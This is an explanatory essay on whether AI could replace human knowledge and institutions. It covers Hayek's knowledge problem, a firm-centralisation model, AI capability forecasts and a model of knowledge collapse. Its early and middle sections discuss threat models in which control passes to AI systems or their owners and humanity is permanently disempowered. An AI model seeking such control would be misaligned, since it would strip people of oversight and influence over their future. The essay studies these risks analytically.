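# Could AI Replace Human Knowledge and Institutions?

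## What is being claimed, and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do mental work, such as translating a letter, writing a program or judging whether an X-ray shows a tumour. Older systems each did one such job, but the large language models that companies now train on vast collections of text can do many. A growing number of writers therefore ask what would happen to human knowledge, and to the courts, universities, markets and governments that people run, if such systems came to do most intellectual work better and more cheaply than people.

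The strongest short version of the argument is that once AI can do most intellectual work, it will gather what people know, add to it faster than they can, and answer questions better than any human expert. People will consult it first and check it less and less, until its account of the world is the only one most of them have. The argument also holds that institutions have served people largely because they could not run without people's work and cooperation, which is the central point of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). When AI supplies the work, that reason disappears, and control passes to the AI systems or to whoever owns them. This can happen without anyone planning it or seizing control, because each step is a reasonable choice by someone who wants better work at a lower price.

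That is really four claims:

1. AI can replace human knowledge, in the sense that it can hold, use and extend what people know without their help.
2. People will treat AI's account as reality and stop checking it against anything else.
3. Institutions will run without people.
4. Power will move to AI systems, or to the people and companies that own them.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A driver who follows a satellite navigation system down a closed road has mistaken the machine's account for reality, although anyone living on that road knows more about it. A pension fund could run entirely on software without any shift in power, provided that its members could still dismiss the trustees and the trustees could still replace the software. A company that owned the assistant everybody consults could gain great power over a country whose courts and parliament still consisted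 entirely of people. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of the routes by which AI might lead to catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that evidence for one step on such a route does not automatically support the whole of it. An AI system's strong record in mathematics, for example, is not evidence that AI will replace a parliament.

Some critics reject the idea that AI could replace human intelligence. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), an essay on language models and the philosophy of language, calls it a category error because intelligence grows out of living bodies and shared social life and so can't be transferred to a machine. On this view, even a system with the same computing capacity as a brain would not take part in the practices in which people interpret one another and hold one another to norms. This is a good objection to the claim that AI could duplicate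 a human mind, but a much weaker one to the claim that AI could substitute for one. A firm that wants a contract reviewed needs only a sound review, not a copy of its lawyer. If it can buy that review elsewhere, the lawyer's position changes even if the essay is right about intelligence.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a different complaint in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They class language models with markets and bureaucracies, as ways of reorganising relations among people. They argue that someone who reads a model's answer is in contact with the many authors whose texts trained it, though the machinery in between hides this. On this view, AI carries human knowledge in a new form and replaces nothing, and hopes or fears of a bureaucracy without humans are misplaced. The description fits AI that restates what people have written better than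 AI that proves theorems no human had proved, and Farrell and Shalizi themselves set aside scientific uses such as predicting protein shapes. Their view also does little to rebut the claim about power, since markets and bureaucracies are social technologies too and both have made some people very powerful.

### The terms

Broad capability means competence across most kinds of intellectual work, rather than skill at one task. A pocket calculator does long division better than anyone but can do only arithmetic. An office manager who drafts letters, reads the lease, settles quarrels and notices errors in the electricity bill has broad capability on a small scale. Writers on AI often use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for something similar, but they define it in different ways, and the differences matter when they predict when it will arrive.

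An institution is a lasting set of roles, rules and norms through which people act together. A public library's librarians retire and its books wear out, but the job of librarian, the borrowing rules and the expectation that readers return books continue. Replacing everyone who works in an institution is therefore not obviously the same as abolishing it. The claim that institutions will "run without people" should specify which people, because a library may still be a library without staff, but probably not without readers.

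Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down and may be unable to state. For example, a baker can tell by touch when dough is ready but would struggle to explain how. Such knowledge is a problem for the claim that AI can replace what people know, because a system that learns from text can learn only what people have written down and what it can infer from that.

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others, as distinct from skill at making them. A spectator may see a foul more clearly than the referee does but still cannot award the penalty. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of how people talk about AGI, applies the same idea to politics. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, it treats democracy as a form of intelligence, a process in which people argue over their problems and revise their answers. On this view, AI can contribute solutions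 to social problems only if people remain free to dissent from them and contest them. If that is right, no increase in an AI's skill would give it the right to govern. Whether people should nevertheless hand some decisions to more capable systems is a separate question, which the heads of AI companies quarrelled over publicly in November 2026.

Concentration of power is a shift of control over others and over resources to fewer people, organisations or systems. When one supermarket drives a dozen shops out of a small town, it sets the prices, chooses the suppliers and decides who gets most of the retail jobs. The supermarket may still be cheaper and better stocked than the shops were. Power can concentrate even while service improves, which is partly why the argument about AI is hard to dismiss.

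### Three senses of human centrality

Writers who fear that people will lose their central place in civilisation may have any of three roles in mind. People are the ones who understand how things work, who choose what to do, and whom farms, hospitals and governments exist to serve.

Suppose an AI system finds a treatment for a disease, but no human understands why it works. The treatment still serves the patient's interests, and the patient hears the likely benefits and side effects and decides whether to accept it. Only human understanding of the disease has been lost. By contrast, a good home serves a small child's interests, but the parents make nearly all the decisions.

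The senses are separable, but they depend on one another. A patient who cannot examine the reasons for a treatment has to choose on trust, and a person who chooses on trust for long enough may be choosing in name only. People disagree about whether AI will make us better or worse at deciding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Of the experts, 58.3% expected AI to make people in the United States better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Only 36.9% of the public agreed, and 39% thought people would get worse at them. These are guesses about the future and don't settle the question, but the gap suggests that the public worries more than AI experts do about people losing the habit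 of deciding.

### Replacing a task, a role or an institution

"Replace" can mean taking over a task, a role or an institution. In radiology, reading a scan is a task. The radiologist's role also includes choosing which further tests to order, advising the surgeon and taking responsibility for mistakes. The institution is the body that sets the standard for radiologists, licenses them, hears complaints against them and answers to the public for their conduct.

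AI has now taken over the reading of some mammograms. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained a CE mark, which a medical device needs before a company can sell it in the European Union, for a system that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first clearance of its kind. Earlier software marked suspicious areas or gave a risk score, and a doctor still read the image. The change could affect a lot of work. *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (Pixel Magazine, 2026) reports that most European screening programmes read every mammogram twice, and that Vara estimates about 97% of examinations are normal. The system will clear a smaller share than that if it is at all cautious.

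The radiologist's role survives because anything that the system does not find clearly normal still goes to at least one radiologist, as Pixel Magazine notes, and a radiologist's training matters most in the hard cases. Predictions in this field have gone wrong before by treating the role as if it were only the task of reading images. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, forecast that radiologists would soon be obsolete. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores public predictions, marks his forecast as missed. That does not make the role safe, because hospitals may in time employ fewer radiologists if software takes over most of the reading. For now, though, Europe is short of radiologists, which is a large part of the system's appeal.

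The Vara case leaves the institution intact and even depends on it. The software may clear mammograms alone because a European certification system allows it to, under rules that people wrote and can change. To replace that system, an AI would have to set the standards, judge complaints and withdraw licences, and doctors, patients and courts would have to accept its rulings as binding. Skill is enough to take over a task, but taking over an institution of this kind also requires legitimacy, which an AI does not gain by reading scans more accurately.

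### What AI can do now, and when broad capability might arrive

As of December 2026, AI models are strong, and still improving quickly, at work whose results a computer can check, such as coding. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR is a non-profit organisation that gives models tasks people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. On its original measure, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially in the November 2026 update. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics. It does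 less well where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So AI is very capable across a wide range of work but does not yet have broad capability in the full sense. Forecasts of when it will get there range from the next year or so to the middle of the century and beyond.

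The later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. It asked when there would be a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates assume that before 2100 more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Under that assumption, the experts' median answers also give a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2065. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave the assumption an 80% probability, so the experts' answers imply a chance of roughly 40%, rather than 50%, that the system arrives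 by 2050.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a much earlier date. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The group's forecasts for 2027 assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. The group means systems better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher standard of skill than the panel's, so a looser definition does not explain the earlier date. The forecast moved a long way, mainly because of one METR report, and another report could move it back. The METR report estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI causing a speed-up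 that large was under 4% in even the most aggressive of the group's own models.

The panel's dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. In the panel's own survey, for example, members expected the best model to manage software tasks of three to four hours with 80% success by the end of 2026, but METR had published a result of three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. However, Todd mostly scored forecasts of test results and company revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on jobs and economic output by now. The disagreement between 2027 and 2050 is largely about whether rapid gains on easily checked work will carry over to work that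 is hard to check, and past progress on easily checked work doesn't show whether they will.

Much of the argument does not depend on when AI becomes broadly capable. People can come to rely on AI's account of the world while its judgment is still poor, and a company can grow powerful by selling a system that does only part of a professional's job. But the claims that AI can replace human knowledge and that institutions will run without people do require something close to broad capability.

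### Permanent disempowerment

The most extreme possibility in the argument is that people permanently lose control of their future. Kulveit and colleagues call humans disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a permanent form of this condition, in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic means of restoring it. People might remain alive, numerous and even rich. They could still be central in the sense of being served, but they would no longer make the decisions.

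Delegation alone does not meet the definition. A town that lets software plan its bus routes gives up very little influence as long as the council can cancel the contract and someone can still draw up a timetable. If the planners have retired and the old records are gone, taking the work back will be slow and expensive, but still possible. The loss becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way to reverse it, for instance because the council's vote no longer affects how the buses run. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that formal authority could outlast real influence, with people still holding office and casting votes that change nothing. They also point out that a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims the loss is permanent has to explain what would prevent recovery.

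The definition also leaves open whose influence counts. Humanity as a whole would have lost control if AI systems themselves held it. But if a few owners held control through AI, some people would still be steering civilisation while nearly everyone else had no say, and a measure of total "human influence" might not show this.

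## How AI could gather dispersed knowledge in one place

For AI to replace human knowledge, people would first have to get that knowledge into a machine. Textbooks and research papers are easy to collect, but an economy runs largely on what particular people know about their own customers, machines and streets, which is much harder to collect. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his argument against central planning on this difficulty. Some economists now think that capable AI weakens his argument.

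### Hayek's knowledge problem

The case came out of a debate about socialism. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership, factories and machines would have no genuine market prices, and planners could not work out how best to use them. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered in the 1930s that a well-informed planning board could set the prices itself. Lange suggested that the board use trial and error, revising a price whenever goods ran short or piled up.

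Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that the board would never have the information it needed. He accepted that if one mind held all the facts about resources, techniques and people's wants, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. He also accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But people also rely on context-specific knowledge, which is knowledge of the particular circumstances of one person or place. A shipper, for example, earns a living by filling half-empty steamers, and an estate agent by knowing which opportunities are open this week. Much of this knowledge is useful only briefly, and only to someone who is free to act on it.

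Reporting such knowledge to the centre tends to destroy it. Hayek pointed out that statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place or quality, though those differences may matter a great deal to a particular decision. A ministry may know that the country has 10,000 tonnes of flour without knowing that one bakery's flour is damp. He also thought planners underrated change. If nothing ever changed, they could draw up one good plan and keep to it, but suppliers fail to deliver and managers have to adjust every day. So he wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

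That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices provide that information. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a source of supply has gone or someone has found a new use for the metal. The price rises, and users of tin everywhere use less, though most of them never learn why it became scarce. They respond correctly to the shortage without anyone having gathered the facts about it. A faster computer therefore doesn't answer Hayek's objection, because the planner never receives the facts it would need to process.

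### Why control should follow knowledge

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether dispersed knowledge could now be gathered in one place. Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist at Stanford, and Zoë Hitzig was at OpenAI when they presented the work. They assume AI that can do all the mental work people can, and ask how it would change where in a business decisions are best made.

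Their framework is the property-rights theory of the firm. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so it matters who controls the shop or the van when something unforeseen comes up. An owner who could carry on alone can bargain for a better share of the earnings, and expecting that share gives them more reason to make efforts that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The best ownership arrangement draws the most valuable effort out of everybody.

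The simplest version of the model has a head office and two café managers. They agree on who will own the cafés, each then decides how much effort to invest, and finally they divide the earnings. They divide them by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. Two numbers matter most:

- λ, the coordination multiplier, is how many times more a manager's extra effort produces when head office directs the cafés jointly. A value of 1 means that joint direction adds nothing.
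- α, local autonomy, runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of that effort's value that the manager could still realise without head office.

Let v be what an extra unit of effort adds when a manager works with head office on her own café only. Leaving out a part that is the same under either arrangement, the effort earns her the following:

| | Manager owns her café | Head office owns both cafés |
|---|---|---|
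| Her knowledge cannot be transferred | v/6 + αv/2 | v/6 |
| Her knowledge can be transferred | v/6 + αv/2 | λv/6 |

When the knowledge cannot be transferred, each café is useless without its own manager, so owning the second café doesn't strengthen head office's bargaining position with the first manager. Taking over her café only removes her fallback, which weakens her incentive to learn. The managers should therefore own the cafés, however large λ is. This is Hayek's conclusion, with the added reason that a manager in control has more incentive to acquire the knowledge.

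When the knowledge can be transferred, head office can run the cafés together without depending on either manager. Its own incentive to invest is then stronger if it owns them. So it is enough for λv/6 to be larger than v/6 + αv/2, which simplifies to the condition for centralising that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give:

λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, for example, central ownership is better whenever λ is above 1.6. It can also be better when λ is lower, for instance if head office's own investment is especially valuable.

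### Two ways AI could move control to the centre

AI could make knowledge transferable by writing down what used to be tacit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that software already digitises old records and learns working habits from transcripts, eye-tracking and data from self-driving cars. It also finds patterns that no person knew, as in fraud detection. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but they argue that Walmart's head office can now know this better than the shopkeeper by using detailed till data.

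Suppose the manager of one branch of a grocery chain decides what to order. She knows that the school fair is on Saturday and that the building site across the road has shut. Her judgment earns the branch £500 a week more than a standard order would. Head office could save £300 a week by ordering for all the branches together and filling its lorries, but it would lose what she knows. The chain is therefore £200 a week better off leaving the ordering to her.

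Now the chain records every sale, adds the weather and a calendar of local events, and trains a model that recovers £350 of her £500. Central ordering is now worth £650 a week, more than the £500 from her judgment. The manager still has £150 worth of knowledge that the model lacks, but she no longer decides what to order. The model needed to recover only a little over £200, or 40% of what her judgment was worth, because head office's savings made up the rest. It can therefore become profitable to overrule local people before AI matches their knowledge.

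AI could also let the centre process more. Even if every branch sent in everything it knew, no human head office could think about it all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent this limit by supposing that a head office with N branches can handle only K of them, and gets the coordination gain only on those. If the branches are alike, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 branches, λ = 2 and α = 0.2, the condition holds once K, the number of branches head office can handle, reaches 61. With two branches and no limit on processing, the formula reduces to the earlier one. Models that read hundreds or thousands of pages at once, and look up relevant facts in far larger collections, raise K. As K rises, smaller gains from coordination are enough to justify central control.

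### The evidence from firms

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. Their most direct evidence comes from shops. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system to dictate when each shop should mix dough, call in extra staff or hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said its co-founder, Debbi Fields. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers came to choose what each store stocked and how much of it.

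In American retailing, the four largest companies' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. The share of retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Across the whole private sector, the average share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger, though mainly in sales rather than staff.

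These trends fit the predictions but don't test them well. Most of the change came before AI could do much of this work, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. Chains also grew by buying rivals and opening in new towns, which they might have done with ordinary computers. Above all, market share doesn't measure who makes the decisions, since a huge chain can let its branch managers order what they like and the owner of three shops can refuse to. The one case of an AI in charge was a small online shop that Anthropic handed to a language model in 2025, and it failed to make a profit.

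*Predictive Analytics And the Changing Manufacturing Employment Relationship*, by Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian, compares data from 2010 and 2015 on more than 25,000 American factories. Where factories used data to make predictions, headquarters tended to choose which data to gather and to delegate fewer decisions. These factories also became more efficient, according to a summary by the Kenan Institute, a business research centre at the University of North Carolina. The findings are close to what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict, but they show only a correlation, and the data predate modern language models.

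Older evidence suggests that a technology's effect on plant managers' autonomy depends on what the technology does. In *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues studied firms in the United States and seven European countries. Planning software that gave plant managers better information was associated with more autonomy for them, while data networks were associated with less. An AI assistant that answers a plant manager's questions resembles the planning software, while an AI system that sends the plant's data to headquarters for a decision resembles the network.

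*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,100 public companies that found fewer layers of management after firms adopted AI. These firms did not necessarily become more centralised. Head office may be directing the staff itself, or the staff may be managing themselves, and a count of layers doesn't show which.

### AI in the hands of the shopkeeper

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the published discussion of the chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralise power within organisations but thinks it could also decentralise it. He notes that tacit knowledge is often held at headquarters. A franchise company's skill in marketing and supply chains is hard to write down, whereas its manual already sets out much of what a local outlet does. If AI makes tacit knowledge transferable, a franchisee could acquire the skills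 of headquarters and leave the franchise.

AI could also help the branch manager in the grocery example. Suppose she gets her own AI tools and uses them to see what other branches have in stock and arrange to share lorries with them. If she captures £200 of the £300 that head office would have saved, her ordering is worth £700 a week, against £650 for head office with its model. In the formal version, her tools raise α because she can do more alone. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.5, λ must exceed 2.5 rather than 1.6 to guarantee that central ownership is better, so a λ of 2 is no longer enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge can also flow outwards, but they expect centralisation to prevail wherever coordination matters a lot. Their model does not establish how often it matters that much.

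Goldfarb also points to evidence that individuals gain from AI. In an innovation challenge, people working alone with AI matched teams working without it. Platforms such as Shopify give small sellers sophisticated tools for payments and logistics but leave business decisions to them. He adds that AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did, with 40% of American adults under 65 using generative AI by late 2024. He also says the chapter gives no reason to expect access to stay narrow. He makes a stronger case that individuals gain skills than that they gain independence. Sellers decide what to sell, but the platform sets the terms, and who owns the models and computing power may matter more than how many people use them.

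Centralisation might also be temporary in some firms. In *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design*, Shirangi and Pittinsky (2026) propose that firms first automate routine tasks, then centralise decisions as their AI improves. Some firms stay centralised, while others retrain their staff and hand decisions back to them, with AI support. The theory has no data of its own, but it gives a reason not to assume that a firm's first years with AI show how it will eventually be organised.

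### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Hayek's followers object that much of the knowledge AI would need to gather does not exist until somebody acts. For example, an entrepreneur who opens a Korean bakery in a small town finds out whether the town will support one. Neither she nor her customers knew this before she opened, so no system could have collected it from them.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* makes this objection directly to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. Its best example is the Walkman. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched it in 1979 although the company's surveys repeatedly suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that could not record. People came to want one partly because it existed. The essay also retells the economist Israel Kirzner's story of a mother who pays five dollars for a toy to calm her baby and then sees that it is only marbles in a plastic container.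 She had both in her kitchen but had never thought of combining them. A planner with a complete list of everyone's possessions could miss the same opportunity.

The essay's other main argument is weaker. It describes a bank manager who senses in a meeting that a borrower is in trouble, from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and their past dealings. The essay argues that no amount of processing power would give a machine her understanding, because years of first-hand experience have shaped what she notices. It concedes that driving was once a standard example of tacit skill and that cars now drive themselves, but replies that reading people is a different kind of problem. Even if it is, the bank can do without her understanding if a model using account records predicts repayment more accurately than she does.

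The point about discovery is harder to answer, and it applies to the grocery chain too. The chain's model learned from years in which different managers tried different things. Once head office places every order, those trials stop and the records become outdated. Head office can run its own trials, such as stocking a new cheese in 20 branches but not in 20 others. These would answer many small questions, perhaps better than the managers' guesses did, but they would not test an idea that nobody at head office had thought of or that somebody there had already rejected.

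Still, discovery does not require every decision to be local. Morita was at the top of a large company and overruled nearly everyone below him. The Walkman needed someone with the authority to try it and customers who were free to refuse it. An economy of a few hundred very large firms could still provide both, though fewer people would have the chance to try something their superiors thought foolish. In an economy with a single planner, nobody outside the plan could prove it wrong.

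### Central planning, or just more centralisation

The strong form of the claim is that AI makes it possible to plan a whole economy. The legal scholar Feng Xiang, quoted in Robson and Tosi's *AI and Political Economy*, describes AI as the first real alternative to market signals. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model does not show this, although the title and opening of their chapter invite the comparison. Goldfarb has doubts about drawing conclusions about socialism from the model. One reason for doubt is that the model compares arrangements by the surplus they produce, which a firm can measure because it buys and sells at market prices. A planner who had absorbed every firm would have no such prices, which was Mises's original objection. The argument therefore supports a firm like Walmart growing larger, but not its becoming the only company in the economy.

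*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a central planner with markets in a simulation of 150 industries. The planner did much better. Its average loss, a combined score for shortages, inequality, pollution and other failings, was 0.10, against 0.31 for a simple market and 0.27 for an improved one. But Fernández Salguero says that the design favours the planner. The planner has information about which industries need which inputs, and the firms don't use that information. In a typical run, about 41% of industries had no firm at all in the market version, and the program fixed the planner's rights violations at zero. Nobody in the simulation could invent a product, either, so it leaves out the part of Hayek's case that is hardest to answer.

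The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) reports the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that AI will struggle to predict systems whose parts influence one another, an argument he takes from a later essay by Hayek. An economy is such a system, and people would change their behaviour in response to a plan. This is an argument against planning everything in detail, but a much weaker one against forecasting next week's demand for milk.

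A planner who could calculate perfectly might still do terrible things. In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu recalls the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin, he argues, had enough information and used it to take as much grain from the region as possible. Acemoglu regards "AI socialism" as only a superficial challenge to Hayek, since it leaves out who would hold power and how the economy would produce new information.

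Most of these objections don't rule out the weaker claim that society will become much more centralised. One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay compared an ant colony with a human body. Neither has a central planner, and individual cells do most of the body's work, but the body is far more centralised. In their workshop slides, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson accept that some decisions will stay local, if only because signals take time to travel, but say the economy "could still be vastly more centralized than today". This could happen one kind of decision at a time, as in the grocery chain, by gathering just enough knowledge to make central decisions better than local ones.

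The change is most likely where decisions are frequent, similar and well recorded, such as ordering stock, setting prices or scheduling repairs. It is less likely where cases are rare or conditions change quickly. Law can block it even where it would be profitable, by limiting mergers or requiring a licensed person to decide. The weaker claim is therefore plausible for large parts of business, but the evidence does not yet show that AI is causing this change across the economy. By Goldfarb's argument, the change could go in either direction wherever local people get good tools of their own.

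Acemoglu worries more about companies than planners. Hayek relied on markets to keep knowledge and decisions spread out, but the firms leading AI development centralise information, and a large share of humanity could end up getting its information from the same model. Acemoglu therefore uses Hayek's case for decentralisation to argue for regulation, which Hayek's admirers have usually opposed.

Centralisation may also leave less knowledge to gather. The branch manager learned about the school fair because she was responsible for the ordering. When head office takes that over, she has less reason to find out about such events, and her successor may never learn about them at all. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a related danger for society as a whole, in which good AI advice leads people to stop learning.

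## How reliance on AI could shrink what people know together

A gardener on an allotment site finds her tomatoes wilting. She studies the leaves, reads about blight, talks to the growers on either side and concludes that a new fungus has reached the district and that her plot is vulnerable because it drains badly. Her knowledge of the drainage is context-specific and helps only her, but the other growers pick up the general knowledge about the fungus when she talks about it. The following summer, she sends a photograph of a wilting plant to an AI assistant and gets the right treatment for her plot within seconds. She saves the crop and most of a weekend, but has nothing to pass on to the other growers.

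In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, people learn mainly to solve their own problems, and their effort also produces a little general knowledge. If AI solves those problems directly, people lose their main reason to learn, and that general knowledge is no longer produced. This can happen even when everyone acts sensibly, because each person's contribution to general knowledge is so small that she gains almost nothing from it and ignores it when deciding how much to learn. Economists call the effect of her learning on other people an externality.

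Two further assumptions make the side effect dangerous. The first is that general knowledge goes out of date as new diseases, tools and laws appear, so people have to keep replenishing it. The second is that the two kinds of knowledge depend on each other. In the main version of the model, knowing the details of a case is useless without the general knowledge to make sense of them, just as a doctor who records every symptom can't treat a patient without knowing how diseases work.

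### How the stock runs down

One equation tracks general knowledge from each period to the next. In simplified symbols, it is:

X(t+1) = 1 / [S + 1/(X(t) + c)]

- t numbers the periods. Each period has a new group of people, who inherit what earlier groups worked out.
- X(t) is the precision of general knowledge at the start of period t. Precision is one divided by the variance of people's best estimate, so a high X means that estimates are usually close to the truth, and zero means that people know nothing useful.
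- c is the new general knowledge that people's efforts add during the period. It is the product of how much effort each person makes, how many people pool what they learn, and how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields.
- S is the rate at which the world changes. Acemoglu and colleagues write it as Σ², the variance of the random change between one period and the next.

Suppose S is 0.1, and X and c are both 5. Learning raises precision from 5 to 10, which leaves uncertainty of 1/10, or 0.1. Change in the world adds another 0.1, for a total of 0.2. Precision X is then 1/0.2, or 5 again, so learning has exactly replaced the knowledge that went out of date.

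If AI permanently cuts c to 0.5, the stock shrinks toward 2 and levels off there, because 1/(0.1 + 1/2.5) = 2. If nobody learns at all, uncertainty grows by 0.1 each period. Over ten periods it rises from 0.2 to 1.2, and X falls from 5 to about 0.83.

The model counts an estimate as good enough if it falls within one unit of the truth, so each level of X corresponds to a chance of being right:

| New knowledge each period | General knowledge (X) | Chance that an estimate is good enough |
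|---|---|---|
| c = 5 | stays at 5 | 97% |
| c = 0.5 | settles at 2 | 84% |
| c = 0 | 0.83 after ten periods, still falling | 64% |

If people's effort stays fixed, the decline is fairly gentle. A 90% cut in learning lowers the stock of general knowledge by 60% and the chance of being right by only 13 percentage points. The decline can be much steeper in the full model, because people choose how much effort to make and make less when there is less general knowledge to build on.

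### Why the decline can feed on itself

Each person keeps learning until a little more effort would cost as much as it is worth to her. The paper's condition for this is:

e^(α−1) = D × G(X) × λ × g(Y)

The left side is the burden of a little more effort, where e is her effort and α, which is above 1, sets how steeply the burden rises. On the right, D is the extra value of having both kinds of knowledge. G(X) is the chance that her general knowledge is good enough. λ is how much she learns about her own case from a unit of effort. Y is how precisely she knows that case from all sources, including AI, and g(Y) is how much a little more precision would improve her chance of getting it right. The better she already knows the case, the smaller g(Y) is.

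AI advice raises Y, so g(Y) falls and the gardener studies less. When everybody studies less, X declines, which lowers G(X) and makes studying even less worthwhile. The gardener first stops reading about blight because the assistant handles it. Later she finds that reading would do her little good, because nobody on the site knows enough about the new diseases to help her interpret what she sees.

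Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1% (1/(α − 1) in the paper's notation). Collapse can become a trap only if the elasticity is above 4. Even at 4, people respond strongly, cutting their effort to learn by about a third when the reward falls by 10%.

The number 4 comes from comparing how quickly effort and the learning needed to maintain X fall as X shrinks. When X is already small, halving it cuts the learning needed to about a quarter, because there is less to go out of date. Halving X also lowers G(X) by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of 2. With an elasticity of 4, effort falls by the fourth power of that factor, also to a quarter, which is just enough to maintain the stock. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, and the stock shrinks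 further.

In the earlier example, suppose AI advice is so good that a person's own effort barely affects Y, and that learning adds 0.5 when X is 5. With fixed effort, X settles at 2. With an elasticity of 2, it settles at about 1.7, and with an elasticity of 6, it keeps falling towards zero.

Collapse is certain only if the elasticity is above 4 and the AI is accurate enough. If the elasticity is above 4 but the AI is below a critical accuracy, a society can end up with either plenty of general knowledge or none, depending on whether it starts above or below a tipping point. Better AI raises that tipping point. Above the critical accuracy, general knowledge runs down to nothing from any starting level, so a small improvement in AI that crosses this threshold could change the long-run result from plentiful knowledge to none. If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge doesn't collapse,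 but better AI still reduces it.

Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate how elastic effort is. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call this the pivotal unknown and expect it to vary between occupations. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and can be held legally liable, so they may keep learning even when AI answers well. People who learn something only to get a chore done have much less reason to. Kallel and El Louadi also rightly object to claims on social media that the model mathematically guarantees the destruction of human knowledge. The result holds only under conditions that nobody has shown to be met.

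The threshold of 4 also depends on how closely the two kinds of learning are linked. In one extension, halving effort cuts the contribution to general knowledge by only about 30%, and the elasticity then has to exceed 8 for collapse to occur. A site where growers meet every month, regardless of how their tomatoes are doing, is less prone to collapse than one where they talk only in emergencies.

### Better advice and worse lives

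More accurate AI helps people directly by giving them better advice about their own cases, but harms them indirectly by reducing general knowledge. The gain from better advice shrinks as the advice approaches perfection, while the harm grows because each bit of general knowledge matters more when little remains. Under a technical condition on how much people initially know about their own cases, welfare rises with AI's accuracy up to some level and then falls. Near the point where general knowledge collapses, people know less even about their own cases, because they give up more learning than the better advice replaces.

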